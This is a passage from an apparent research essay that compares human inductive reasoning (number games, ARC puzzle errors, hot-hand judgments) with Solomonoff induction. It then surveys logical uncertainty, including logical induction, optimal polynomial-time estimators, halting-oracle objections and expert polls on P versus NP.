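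- 31 early: 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36, 39
- 31 late: 30, 33, 24, 21, 36, 31, 39

People who saw 31 early settled on a rule like "numbers around 30" and stuck to it, although all the later examples were multiples of three. People who saw 31 late settled on multiples of three and ignored it.

"Numbers around 30" fits all seven numbers, which lie between 21 and 39, and "multiples of three" fits six, so neither answer is foolish. The problem is that people drew different conclusions from the same numbers.

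A Bayesian learner multiplies the prior of each hypothesis by the probability of each example under that hypothesis, and the result doesn't depend on the order of multiplication. Suppose a learner starts with equal belief in the two categories and allows a 1% chance that any example is a mistake. A multiple of three near 30 fits both categories, so it leaves the odds at 1 to 1. The 31 moves them to 99 to 1 in favour of "numbers around 30". This happens at the second example in one order and at the sixth in the other, but the final odds are the same. Allowing for the sizes of the categories would change the odds equally for both orders.

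This argument assumes that the hypotheses treat the examples as an unordered set. Solomonoff induction can take order into account, because it predicts sequences and some of its programs change what they print partway through. A learner might also suspect that a teacher had put the most typical examples first. So an order effect on its own doesn't prove that people depart from the ideal.

Another part of the experiment is harder to explain this way. Some participants had to memorise three unrelated numbers while they played. Those numbers carry no information about the category, so an ideal learner would draw the same conclusion with or without them. But when 31 came late, people with the extra memory task clung more firmly to their first impression. (When 31 came early, the task made almost no difference.)

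Piriyakulkij and colleagues reproduced both effects with their model, which keeps a limited set of hypotheses and revises it after each example. To imitate the memory task, they cut the set from 70 hypotheses to 20, counting duplicates. If the learner should give a category a probability of 1%, a random draw of 70 hypotheses includes it at least once about half the time, but a draw of 20 includes it only 18% of the time. Once the category drops out of the set, the learner has to think of it again before any evidence can support it.

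These results count against the Prediction reading, in which people's forecasts are close to those of the Solomonoff prior. Because the mistakes followed rules that had fitted the earlier examples, the results support the Search reading, in which people come up with rules and test them.

### Rules that fit only some of the examples

People also settle on rules that the evidence in front of them contradicts. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied wrong answers to puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, usually two to five. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

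In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the least common shape red and all the others blue. The most common wrong answer was to colour the rightmost shape red instead. That rule fits the first two examples but not the third.

The researchers used existing data from more than 1,700 people, who had up to three attempts at each puzzle. They removed probable slips, such as answers to larger puzzles that were wrong in only one or two cells. This left 7,402 wrong attempts by 1,387 people on 723 puzzles. For each wrong answer, they gave a language model a correct program for the puzzle and asked it to edit a few lines so that the program would produce the wrong answer. They ran the edited programs and kept those that produced the person's answer.

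This worked for 49.1% of the wrong attempts. The researchers then ran the successful programs on the examples that people had seen.

| How the reconstructed rule fits the examples | Share of the wrong attempts that programs reproduced |
|---|---|
| Fits some but not all | 20.9% |
| Fits all, but differs from the intended rule on the new grid | 1.7% |
| Fits none | About 77% |

Partial rules therefore account for about a tenth of wrong attempts. Some of the rules in the last row may come from people who found the right rule but applied only part of it.

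A Solomonoff inductor gives no weight to a program that contradicts the data, but it does give weight to a faulty rule with an exception that makes it fit. "Colour the rightmost shape red, except in the third example" fits every example and still gives the wrong answer on the new grid. If the exception adds 10 bits to the program, and "least common" takes 6 bits more than "rightmost", the correct rule is 4 bits shorter and has 16 times the weight. With other lengths the faulty rule and its exception could have more weight, so we can't call every partial rule a departure from the ideal.

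The order of the examples mattered here too. On the puzzles for which a human had written the correct program, 41.0% of the partial rules fitted the first example or the first few, and 17.0% fitted the last example or the last few. Program length doesn't explain the difference, because an exception for the third example adds about as much length as one for the first. Forgetting is an unlikely cause, since all the examples stayed on the screen. LeGris and colleagues suggest that people work through the examples in order and stop early, but they also note that puzzle designers may put simple examples first, in which case a rule that overlooks a later complication will still fit the early ones.

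The rules reconstructed from wrong answers were also short, with programs 19.1% shorter than the correct ones for the same puzzles. Editing tends to shorten programs anyway, so the researchers ran the same procedure on correct answers, and those programs shrank by only 5.2%. The shortening was greater when the correct program was longer. However, the method could not produce a program with more lines than the original, so it probably missed people who overcomplicated the rule.

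This evidence counts against the Search reading's claim that people keep only the rules that fit. It also counts against the Prediction reading, at least where people could have found the correct rule by checking one more example. But it doesn't count against the Weighting reading, in which people believe the shorter of two rules more strongly when both fit equally well. People even seem to like short rules enough to accept some that don't fit.

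### Patterns people miss and patterns they imagine

Most people would probably see no pattern in the sequence 17, 20, 29, 25, 13, 8, 24, 10, 30, 28, 22, 4. But each number is the remainder when three times the previous number is divided by 31, so the next number is 12. Programmers have long used rules of this kind, with much larger numbers, to produce numbers that look random.

Listing a number between 1 and 30 takes about 4.9 bits. If the rule and its starting number together take 35 bits, they are shorter than the list once it has eight numbers. A Solomonoff inductor whose machine can encode the rule this briefly would soon predict the sequence well.

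A computer could test every multiplier and divisor up to 100, about 10,000 combinations, in less than a second. So limits on computation don't explain why people fail here, though they do explain why people can't predict the streams used in cryptography. The example therefore counts against even the weaker claim that people predict about as well as any efficient method could. It counts less against the Range reading, on which people can learn any pattern that a program can generate. Someone who thought of looking at remainders could find the rule, and most people can follow it once they know it.

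People also see patterns in sequences that have none. In *The Hot Hand in Basketball* (1985), Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky showed 100 basketball fans several series of 21 hits and misses and asked whether each looked like chance, a streaky player or an alternating one. A chance series switches between hits and misses about half the time, but 62% of the fans said that such a series looked streaky and 32% said it looked like chance. The series that fans most often picked as chance switched 70% or 80% of the time. Statisticians have since disputed the study's claim that real players don't have hot streaks, but that doesn't affect the results on how fans judged these series.

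The fans thought the more predictable series looked more random. The best code for a sequence that switches 75% of the time uses about 0.81 bits per symbol, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin, which saves nearly 190 bits over 1,000 symbols. This counts against the Weighting reading if the description language treats streaks and alternation alike. The belief that a coin should switch often also leads to the gambler's forecasts in the earlier example, which count against the Prediction reading.

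A defender could reply that streaks are common in life. Rain tends to follow rain, and a shop that was busy an hour ago is probably still busy. Suppose a fan is deciding whether a series came from pure chance or from a streaky source that switches 40% of the time. A series with 10 switches out of a possible 20 is only about 1.5 times as probable under chance as under the streaky source. If the fan initially thought the streaky source was twice as likely, the fan would be right to keep believing in streaks.

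That explanation works only for short sequences. With 500 switches out of a possible 1,000, the evidence favours chance over streaks by a factor of about 700 million, enough to outweigh any sensible prior in favour of streaks. A better experiment would show people very long sequences, with summaries so that they needn't remember each symbol. If they still saw streaks, a reasonable prior could not explain their mistake.

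### Do built-in expectations refute the comparison?

A preference for streaks could come from experience, but children seem to have some expectations very early. Infants a few months old look longer when one solid object appears to pass through another, and newborns turn towards patterns that resemble faces. Many developmental psychologists, including Elizabeth Spelke, think that children are born with some knowledge of objects and of other people.

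Solomonoff induction can start with something like innate knowledge, because the choice of universal machine favours some patterns over others. If evolution gave "solid objects don't pass through each other" a short description in the brain's language, we should compare the brain with Solomonoff induction on a machine that gives it a short description too. We could also think of evolution as having already processed a great deal of data, so that a newborn starts with updated beliefs.

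It matters whether evidence can overturn the expectation. Suppose the expectation favors one hypothesis over a rival by 20 bits, or odds of about a million to one. If each new observation is twice as probable under the rival, the two become equally probable after 20 observations. But if the brain cannot represent the rival at all, no amount of evidence can lead it to that hypothesis. A limit of this kind would weaken the case for the Range reading.

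The expectation about objects looks more like a starting assumption that experience can revise. People who play video games in which characters walk through walls soon expect them to. The response to faces is harder to change. Someone who knows that an electrical socket is not a face may still see a face in it, because part of their visual system keeps responding the same way despite what they know. Examples like this count against the claim that the whole brain approximates Solomonoff induction, but not against a narrower claim about conscious reasoning.

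Researchers also disagree about which expectations are innate. Many psychologists think that biology provides people with a system for exact numbers, and that people build the rest of mathematics on it. *The Cultural Origins of Symbolic Number* (O'Shaughnessy, Gibson and Piantadosi, 2021) argues that this system comes from culture instead. If this is right, "multiples of three" has a short description only for people whose culture taught them to count, and the number game measures a language that its players partly learned.

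So innate expectations alone don't refute the Weighting or Prediction readings. But researchers still have to fix the description language in advance, which for innate concepts would mean identifying them in experiments with infants.

### Are these models fitted after the fact?

Bayesian models of the mind often treat behaviour as optimal, or nearly so. Bowers and Davis object, in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), that a modeller can make behaviour count as optimal by adjusting the prior, the likelihood (how probable each hypothesis makes the data) or the utility function (how much people gain or lose from each outcome).

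For example, a modeller could make the basketball fans' mistake look reasonable by assuming that they expect streaks (a prior), that they misperceive some of the hits and misses (a likelihood), or that overlooking a real streak is worse than imagining a false one (a utility function). If the fans had made the opposite mistake, the opposite assumptions would have worked equally well. Bowers and Davis conclude that Bayesian theories of this kind can explain almost any behaviour as close to optimal.

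The problem can arise even when the prior comes from real data. In a 2006 study, Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked people to guess the length of a poem from the position of a friend's favourite line. They took their prior from the lengths of real poems, but had to assume how people choose favourite lines. They assumed that every line was equally likely to be chosen. If favourites are usually last lines, a favourite at line 12 suggests a poem of 12 lines, and we would draw a different conclusion from the same guesses about how rational people are.

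Bowers and Davis also complain that researchers seldom compare Bayesian models with other kinds. This has begun to change. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) compares several ways of predicting people's answers in the number game. The best was a neural network trained first to imitate Tenenbaum's Bayesian model and then to match people's answers. The log probability it gave those answers, summed over all of them, was 3,175 higher than the Bayesian model's. The Bayesian model came second, ahead of a network trained only on people's answers.

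The Bayesian model captured a lot that the ordinary network did not learn from the same answers, but people also departed from its predictions in ways regular enough for the hybrid to learn. Since Tenenbaum's model considers a limited list of number categories, its success is only indirect evidence about how human inference compares with Solomonoff induction.

### The resource-rational reply

Defenders of Bayesian models can answer that people make the best use of limited time, memory and computation, a view known as resource rationality. Settling on an early rule might then be sensible, because looking for a better one takes effort. This explains the number game well, since people relied more on their first impression when the memory task left them with fewer resources.

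The reply adds a fourth thing to adjust, the effort of thinking. If that effort can be set at any level, every mistake is optimal for someone who finds thinking effortful enough. Even a person who always answers "numbers around 30" without looking at the examples would count as rational. The same behaviour also fits a simpler theory, satisficing, in which people stop at the first rule that seems good enough, whether or not stopping there is worthwhile. LeGris and colleagues think their results are consistent with satisficing, and say researchers would have to model this effort explicitly to establish resource rationality.

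The reply does rule out some results once researchers fix the processing limits in advance. For example, they could use one set of puzzles to estimate how many hypotheses each person can handle, then use that number to predict the same person's mistakes on another set. If the predictions fail, researchers can't save the theory by choosing a new number.

Paying people a lot of money for correct answers would also test whether they settle for partial rules because checking takes time and effort. Checking a rule against the third example of an ARC puzzle takes a few seconds, and the example is on the screen. If the explanation is right, people who know about the reward and have plenty of time should nearly always check. If partial rules remained just as common, the time and effort of checking could not be the reason for them.

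Zhou and colleagues predict that if people build up a library of reusable parts, learning a part should help them with later melodies that contain it, while melodies that don't contain it should stay hard. If practice helped equally with both, the library would not explain the improvement as it does in the model.

Experiments on machines, where researchers can control the amount of computation, provide some evidence that limited resources can cause these errors by producing oversimplified rules. LeGris and colleagues ran the language model GPT-OSS-120B on 400 ARC puzzles at three levels of reasoning effort. Its accuracy fell from 72% at high effort to 51% at medium and 25% at low. On the puzzles used to compare it with people, its wrong answers also came from simpler rules as effort fell. The programs for these rules were 18.6% shorter than the comparison programs at high effort and 29.3%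 shorter at low effort.

But the order effect didn't follow this pattern. It was only at high effort that the model favoured rules that fitted the first examples, and at medium effort it tended towards rules that fitted the last ones. If limited resources alone caused the order effect, it should have been strongest at low effort. People may differ from the model, and an experiment that varied people's time limit would be more relevant.

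Even if extra time and memory aids improved people's answers, that alone would not show that they were getting closer to Solomonoff induction. They could instead be approaching the ideal for a learner with a small description language, which is to weigh every rule in that language correctly. The two ideals would give similar answers on most of the tasks in these experiments, but the sequence that starts 17, 20, 29 could distinguish between them. Researchers could give people hundreds of its numbers, with paper, a calculator and several days, but no hint about remainders. Steady progress on many unrelated sequences like this one would support the Range reading. If people stopped improving while short rules remained undiscovered, Bayesian learning over a limited set of patterns would be the better description.

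## What is logical uncertainty, and why does Solomonoff induction leave it out?

Besides pointing to pattern-finding, Kosoy argued that human intelligence is general because people reason easily about logical claims they have not yet settled. One example is the claim that the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is a 7. Everyone who calculates the digit correctly gets the same answer, so nothing about it is random. But it is still sensible for someone who hasn't calculated it to give the claim a probability of about 10%.

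To see why, imagine you have to set prices for ten tickets, one for each possible digit. Each ticket pays $1 if its digit is correct, and you must buy or sell at the prices you set. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so if your prices add up to less than $1, a customer can buy all ten and make a sure profit. If they add up to more, a customer can profit by selling you all ten. With no reason to favour any digit, you would price each ticket at 10 cents. This price fits the digits that people have already calculated, since 99,800 of the first million are 7s.

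*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) contrasts logical uncertainty with ordinary uncertainty. Suppose we know which program a computer is running but not what it will print. We may be missing its input, such as the result of a coin toss we didn't see, which we can't work out by thinking. Or we may have the input but lack the time to work through the program. The second case is logical uncertainty, which we could resolve by thinking alone.

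### Why the rules of probability demand certainty

Standard probability theory does not allow the 10%. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. In logic, "A implies B" is false only when A is true and B is false. So if the digit is a 7, "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is a 7", and we must be at least as sure of the digit as we are that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument makes us certain of that instead. The only probabilities allowed are 0 and 1, whether or not anyone has done the calculation. Someone who followed the rules perfectly would know every logical consequence of their beliefs, which is called logical omniscience.

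The statistician I. J. Good recognised this problem in 1950 and suggested a weaker standard of consistency for limited reasoners. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage called for extending the theory to account for the effort of thinking. The same year, the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed that the rule about implication should apply only once someone has proved the implication. The logician Haim Gaifman had described in 1964 what consistent probabilities for mathematical sentences would look like for a reasoner with unlimited time. In 2004 he suggested that limited reasoners be required to be consistent only within a restricted set of sentences.

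Relaxing the rules permits a probability of 10% but gives no reason to choose it. Hacking's proposal would let someone who hasn't calculated the digit give 7 a probability of 90%, as long as the other nine digits shared the remaining 10%. Garrabrant and colleagues object that such proposals don't determine which probabilities to use before someone finds a proof.

### What Solomonoff induction takes for granted

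Solomonoff induction has the same problem as standard probability theory, because its formula uses the outputs of all programs and ignores the computation needed to run them. Suppose a Solomonoff inductor has been given the first few thousand digits of pi. A short program that prints pi now has nearly all the weight, so the inductor is almost certain of the next digit. If it skipped ahead, it would be almost as certain of the 87,653rd digit, or of a digit too remote for any computer to reach. It can be unsure which program is producing the digits, but never what a known program will output.

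This separates the two abilities in Kosoy's argument. A brain that performed Solomonoff induction exactly would have no logical uncertainty about pi. If people are good at handling logical uncertainty, Solomonoff's theory can't explain how they do it.

Adding a time limit helps only a little. For a digit that takes too long to calculate, time-bounded induction might well fall back on 10%. But it still only predicts the next symbol in a sequence. Its probabilities don't apply to a claim such as "there are no odd perfect numbers", and it has no way to represent the fact that two unproved claims can't both be true. (A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3, and nobody has found an odd one.)

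Garrabrant and colleagues explain why Solomonoff induction fails when mathematics is turned into a sequence by listing every sentence about whole numbers and writing 1 for true and 0 for false. No program can print a complete and consistent list of this kind that includes the standard axioms of arithmetic, and the Solomonoff prior gives all such lists together a probability of zero. As the inductor learns more axioms, the probability of everything it has learned shrinks towards zero. Its later predictions are ratios of these shrinking probabilities and may not be sensible.

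### A market in mathematical claims

Logical induction starts from the idea of treating probabilities as prices. Garrabrant and colleagues, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, set it up as follows:

1. A slow process of deduction releases theorems day by day. On day n, for example, it might have released every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.
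2. Each day the method sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in every sentence. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents stands for a probability of 10%.
3. Traders buy and sell shares at these prices. Each trader is an efficient program, meaning that the time it takes to choose its trades on day n grows no faster than a fixed power of n.
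4. The prices meet the logical induction criterion if no trader can make unlimited profit while risking a limited amount. Any method with such prices is called a logical inductor.

Suppose that a share in "1 + 1 = 2" costs 90 cents, a share in "1 + 1 ≠ 2" costs 5 cents, and a share in Goldbach's conjecture (the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) costs 98 cents. A trader buys four shares in the first sentence, sells three in the second and sells one in the third, at a net cost of $2.47. If the conjecture is true, the four shares pay $4 and the trader owes $1 on the Goldbach share it sold. That leaves $3, for a profit of 53 cents. If the conjecture is false, the trader owes nothing and the profit is $1.53.

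The simplest way to settle these trades would be to pay out when a proof arrives, but *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that such a market would only price whether a sentence is provable. If a sentence can be neither proved nor disproved, shares in it and in its opposite would both be worthless, although one of the two should be true.

Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by valuing each trader's holdings in every plausible world. A plausible world is any way of labelling every sentence true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems released so far. Suppose a trader buys ten shares in one sentence at 20 cents each and ten in another at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. If a theorem then shows that at least one of the sentences is true, the holdings are worth at least $10 in every remaining world. The trader has made a profit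 even if nobody can ever prove which sentence is true.

A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings, across all days and all plausible worlds, has a lower limit but no upper limit. For example, if "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could exploit the market by buying one share a day. If the theorem were proved on day 10, the trader would have risked at most $5 and would gain 50 cents on every later day.

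This weakens an old argument for the rules of probability. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended those rules by showing that a bookmaker can offer anyone who breaks them a set of bets that is bound to lose. But if the bookmaker may use any logical fact, only a logically omniscient person is safe from such bets. The logical induction criterion protects a logical inductor only against strategies that an efficient program could find.

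### How the algorithm sets prices

To prove that a computer can meet the criterion, Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that does. Each day, the algorithm combines many traders into one, then looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing.

Each day, the algorithm adds one more trader from an infinite list of all efficient traders. It includes many copies of each trader with different budgets, and gives the copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars a weight of 2^-(k+b). It scales down any trade that might exceed the budget and stops any trader that could already have lost its whole budget. Traders that have made money can place larger bets, so they have more influence on the prices.

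A small invented example shows how trading determines a price. Suppose only two traders deal in some sentence, with weights of 1/2 and 1/4. At a price of p dollars, the first buys 10 × (0.8 − p) shares and the second buys 10 × (0.2 − p), where a negative number means selling. After weighting, their combined order is

5 × (0.8 − p) + 2.5 × (0.2 − p)

which is zero when p is 0.6. At 60 cents, one trader buys a share and the other sells one, so the combined trader neither gains nor loses, whatever the truth is.

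This works only if trades change smoothly with the price. If a trader bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or above, no price would make it stop trading. With smooth trades, a standard fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist for any number of sentences at once. The algorithm finds prices close enough to these that the combined trader can gain at most 2^-n dollars on day n in any world, so its total gains never exceed $1. If any efficient trader could make unlimited profit, the combined trader would too, so none can.

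Like Solomonoff induction, this method combines every program of a certain kind and gives more influence to those that have done well, but its programs bet on the results of calculations that nobody has finished.

### What it does with pi

Garrabrant and colleagues choose digits of pi using the Ackermann function, A, which grows so fast that A(4, 4) has far too many digits to write out. Their nth sentence is "digit number A(n, n) of pi is a 7". This sentence is easy to write down, even when nobody could calculate the digit.

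They prove that the price of the nth sentence on day n converges to 10 cents, provided that these digits are hard to predict. This means that no efficient method, even one that can consult the market's prices, can pick out an endless selection of the sentences in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten. Nobody has proved that pi meets this condition, although it's plausible. If it does and the price stayed at 15 cents, a trader could sell a share in each sentence and pay out only 10 cents on average. It would make unlimited profit, as long as it was careful about how much it risked at once. Much later, when the process of deduction reaches a particular digit, the price of the sentence about that digit goes to $0 or $1.

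Logical inductors also find patterns among theorems before they are proved. Suppose a very slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but no proof covers every input. We can prove any single case by running the program, but that may take longer than we have. For large enough n, the price of "the program prints 0, 1 or 2 on input n" is close to $1 by day n, long before the run would finish. The prices of the three outcomes also add up to about $1, even if nobody knows which one the program will print. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

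*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) lists, among the consequences of the logical induction criterion, that a logical inductor with unlimited time can also predict ordinary observations. If we add symbols for the observations to the language, the prices that the market approaches give every string at least a fixed fraction of its Solomonoff prior. The reverse isn't true, because these prices give some probability to the complete lists of mathematical truths, while the Solomonoff prior gives them a probability of zero.

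### Why it is no use in practice

The algorithm searches for prices by brute force, trying one list of prices after another and checking each against every combination of truth values for the sentences involved. Fifty sentences have about 10^15 combinations of truth values and, even with prices in whole cents, about 10^100 possible price lists. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical, and note that it doesn't identify which questions are worth thinking about.

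The price of any provable sentence eventually approaches $1, but even with a cleverer search, no program can calculate, for every sentence, how long to wait. If one could, we could wait that long and use the price to tell whether the sentence was provable, which no program can decide in general.

Logical inductors also generalise less than one might like. Gaifman proposed in 1964 that someone who checks more and more cases of a general claim, and finds that all of them hold, should approach certainty that the claim is true. But if a true general claim is unprovable, the probability a logical inductor gives it stays below some level short of 1 forever. Any computable method whose beliefs end up consistent must fail Gaifman's requirement.

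A bigger problem for comparisons with people is that the criterion doesn't restrict prices on any particular day. We could set all of a logical inductor's prices to zero on day 23, or on any finite number of days, and it would still be a logical inductor. So no record of a person's mathematical judgements, however long or inaccurate, could conflict with the criterion, because their later judgements might still satisfy it. As with the choice of universal machine, researchers have to specify something further, such as how quickly someone's probabilities should respond to a pattern, before they can test people.

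### Kosoy's alternative

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016), from the same year, proposed a theory of how well an efficient program can do on a particular kind of question. Kosoy's example is a bet about a car's number plate, 7614829. A friend who is only guessing bets that the number isn't prime and offers you odds of 10 to 1. About one in 16 numbers near this size is prime. You can quickly check that the number isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which raises the chance by a factor of 2 × 3/2 × 5/4, to about 24%. (Kosoy rounds along the way and gets 22%.) At these odds you need only a 9% chance to break even, so you should take the bet. You would lose, because the number is 271 × 28,099, but your reasoning would still be sound.

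In Kosoy's theory, a problem consists of a question and a probability distribution over inputs, such as "is it prime?" and random seven-digit numbers. An estimator is a program that gives a probability of "yes" for each input. Its error is the average squared difference between that probability and the correct answer, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. About 6.5% of seven-digit numbers are prime, so an estimator that always answers 6.5% has an error of 0.061. One that answers 0 for multiples of 2, 3 or 5 and 24.4% for everything else has an error of 0.049. An estimator is optimal if no efficient program has a noticeably lower error as the inputs get larger.

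By this standard, 24% isn't the optimal answer for the number plate. Efficient programs can test exactly whether a number is prime, so an optimal estimator would give probabilities very close to 0 or 1. The theory is more useful for questions that efficient programs can't answer. If one-way functions exist, there are yes-or-no questions for which always answering 50% is optimal, even though the input determines every answer.

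Kosoy shows that optimal estimates behave much like ordinary probabilities. Under some conditions, for example, the answer is yes for about 70% of the inputs to which the estimator assigns 70%. She also proves that a version of these estimators exists whenever we can efficiently generate examples along with unbiased estimates of their answers. The estimator generates many such examples, runs every sufficiently short program on them for a limited time, and uses the program with the smallest error. This is close to time-bounded induction, except that it uses one program instead of averaging over many.

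A drawback of this approach is that a claim has no probability on its own. We would give 7,614,829 one estimate if it came from a random number plate and a much lower one if it came from a list of mostly products of two primes. Kosoy avoids assigning probabilities to all mathematical sentences because she doubts that such probabilities always make sense. We know how long it would take to settle the bet about the number plate, but a bet about odd perfect numbers might never be settled.

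| | Solomonoff induction | Logical induction | Optimal polynomial-time estimators |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets a probability | The next observation | Every sentence in a formal language | The answer to one kind of question about random inputs |
| Guarantee | Limited total error if the source is computable | No efficient trader makes unlimited profit from limited risk | No efficient program has a noticeably lower average error |
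| Can a computer run it? | No | Yes, but far too slowly to be useful | Yes, for suitable problems |

How well people judge mathematical claims is a separate question, but both theories describe results we could look for, such as probabilities that match how often similar claims turn out to be true.

### A box that solves the halting problem

The difficulty so far has been with calculations that someone could finish given enough time. The LessWrong user Wei Dai has pressed a further objection to Solomonoff induction, about hypotheses that no program can represent.

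Suppose an alien gives us a box and claims that it solves the halting problem. We type in any program, and the box displays whether that program will eventually stop. If the box passed thousands of tests, most of us would give the alien's claim at least a small probability. But Turing's result implies that no program in Solomonoff's sum matches a box that is always right. Solomonoff induction therefore gives the claim a probability of zero, and no number of successful tests can raise it.

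The obvious repair is to let hypotheses refer to halting boxes as well as programs, but Dai's main example in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* is meant to show that repairs of this kind always leave a gap. In the example, we write hypotheses in a richer logical language, and the alien's box now recognises every true sentence of that language. Alfred Tarski proved that a sufficiently rich language can't define truth for its own sentences. The language therefore can't describe the box, and the repaired method gives the box a probability of zero too.

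Dai also has a version based on Berry's paradox, a puzzle about phrases such as "the smallest number that no short phrase describes". Take any probability distribution P over whole numbers, and let x be the smallest number to which P gives less than some extremely tiny probability. That sentence describes x, so a prior that favours everything with a short description ought to give x a higher probability than P does. A commenter replied that the sentence doesn't count as a description in Solomonoff induction, because nobody can use it to compute x. Dai answered that we can't be sure physics rules out a device that finds x and shows it to us.

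### Does it matter for prediction?

Defenders of Solomonoff induction reply that people can't calculate what the box will display either. Suppose a person's forecasts are computable, and the shortest program for them has K bits. By the inequality behind the convergence theorem, the Solomonoff prior gives any string at least 2^-K times the probability that the person gives it, up to a constant factor. This holds even if an uncomputable box produced the string. If K is 1,000 and the person and Solomonoff induction both forecast a million of the box's answers, the person can do better by at most about a thousandth of a bit per answer on average.

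The same reply applies to people who use the box to predict other things. For example, someone might ask it about a conjecture and use the answer to predict which theorems mathematicians will prove. A program can also do this by reading the box's answers in the observations so far and treating them as reliable. Since that program is part of the mixture, a Solomonoff inductor can learn to rely on the box without having a hypothesis in which the box is always right.

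An exact Solomonoff inductor would do far better than any person at predicting a halting box. Suppose we ask about the first million programs on some list, and exactly k of them eventually stop. A short program can print all the right answers by running the million programs side by side until k have stopped, then marking the rest as never stopping. It needs to contain only k (about 20 bits), the number one million and some fixed instructions. If the whole program takes 250 bits, the inductor gives the correct answer a probability of one half or less at most 250 times in a million. But this depends on the same assumption that leaves out logical uncertainty, that someone has already run every program for as long as necessary, so no brain could do the same.

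The reply also relies on K being reasonably small and on human reasoning being computable. Nobody knows how many bits it would take to describe one person's way of forecasting, and if the world contained halting boxes, we couldn't assume that brains were computable.

Even if both assumptions hold, matching someone's forecasts is different from sharing their beliefs. Suppose a mathematician asks the box about a program that looks for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and stops if it finds one. The box displays "never stops". No observation can fully confirm this, so if she wants to know whether the conjecture is true, she has to judge how likely the box is to be right. Solomonoff induction can predict that nobody will report a counterexample next year, but it assigns no probability to the conjecture itself.

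Like people, a logical inductor can consider the hypothesis that a box solves the halting problem, because stating the hypothesis doesn't require being able to calculate what the box will display. The inductor's language can contain the sentence "the box is right about every program", and because the axioms of arithmetic can't refute this sentence, the probability the inductor gives it stays above zero in the limit. Tarski's theorem still prevents the inductor from describing a box that recognises every truth in the inductor's own language.

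## How well do people judge mathematical claims they cannot yet settle?

When Kosoy wrote that people reason easily about uncertain logical claims, she could have meant any of three abilities. The most basic is having degrees of belief, such as being fairly sure of a conjecture without being certain. A harder one is calibration, which means that about 70% of the claims someone gives a probability of 70% turn out to be true. The third is getting closer to the truth by thinking for longer, even without reaching a proof.

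Calibration alone doesn't require much insight. The mathematician Timothy Gowers took five digits from the middle of 2^1200, added the number they form to 1,000,000 and got 1,006,441. *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (Gowers, 2023) argues that before he checked whether this number was prime, it was reasonable to give it a 7% chance, because about 7% of the numbers between 1,000,000 and 1,100,000 are prime. It turned out to be prime. Someone who gives every number in that range a 7% chance is well calibrated, but doesn't distinguish likely primes from even numbers, which can't be prime.

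### What experts think about P and NP

The computer scientist William Gasarch has polled his field three times on whether P = NP (whether problems whose solutions are easy to check are also easy to solve). *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* (Hemaspaandra and Gasarch, 2019) gives the results of all three polls. The last column of the table below leaves out people who didn't choose a side.

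| Poll | Respondents | P ≠ NP | P = NP | P ≠ NP, share of all | P ≠ NP, share of those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 61 | 9 | 61% | 87% |
| 2012 | 152 | 126 | 12 | 83% | 91% |
| 2019 | 124 | 109 | 15 | 88% | 88% |

*Guess Which Way?* (2024), a blog post, presents the rise from 61% to 88% as growing confidence. But the share hardly changed among people who chose a side. In 2002, 22 people answered "don't know". Almost nobody did in 2012, and in 2019 Gasarch used an online form that steered people towards yes or no. The respondents weren't a random sample. For the first poll, Gasarch (2002) posted to newsgroups and emailed theorists whose addresses he had.

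In 2019, Gasarch also separated out the people known to have thought seriously about P versus NP. He reports that 99% of these experts chose P ≠ NP, against 87% of everyone else. He calls his percentages approximate, and these two must be, because a single dissenter would round to 1% of the experts only if there were at least 67 experts. The other 14 dissenters would then be among at most 57 people, making up about 25% or more of that group rather than 13%.

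A vote is not a probability, because someone who is 55% sure and someone who is 99.9% sure vote the same way. The polls still contain some evidence of graded belief. According to Gasarch, the experts were confident about P and NP but not about whether computers can factor large numbers efficiently, where 31% said yes and 62% said no. (If they can, multiplying primes is not a one-way function.)

One question tested how people revise such beliefs. Gasarch asked those who had answered P ≠ NP to imagine three respected theorists waking them at 3 a.m. to say that someone had settled the question, without saying which way. Of the 89 who replied, 72 stuck with P ≠ NP and 17 switched. Either answer can be reasonable. Switching can make sense because a proof that P = NP might need only one clever algorithm, while a proof that P ≠ NP seems a long way off. Suppose someone is 95% sure that P ≠ NP but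 thinks a proof by tomorrow is 50 times as likely if P = NP. The news should change their odds for P ≠ NP from 19:1 to 19:50, which lowers their confidence to about 28%. If they think a proof is only ten times as likely, they should still be about 66% sure and keep their answer. Several respondents also pointed out that the three theorists Gasarch named all believe P ≠ NP.

Some answers were mistakes. Two people said that P = NP but that the polynomial hierarchy, a series of harder problem classes, doesn't collapse. If P = NP, every class in that hierarchy is equal to P, which is what it means for the hierarchy to collapse into P.

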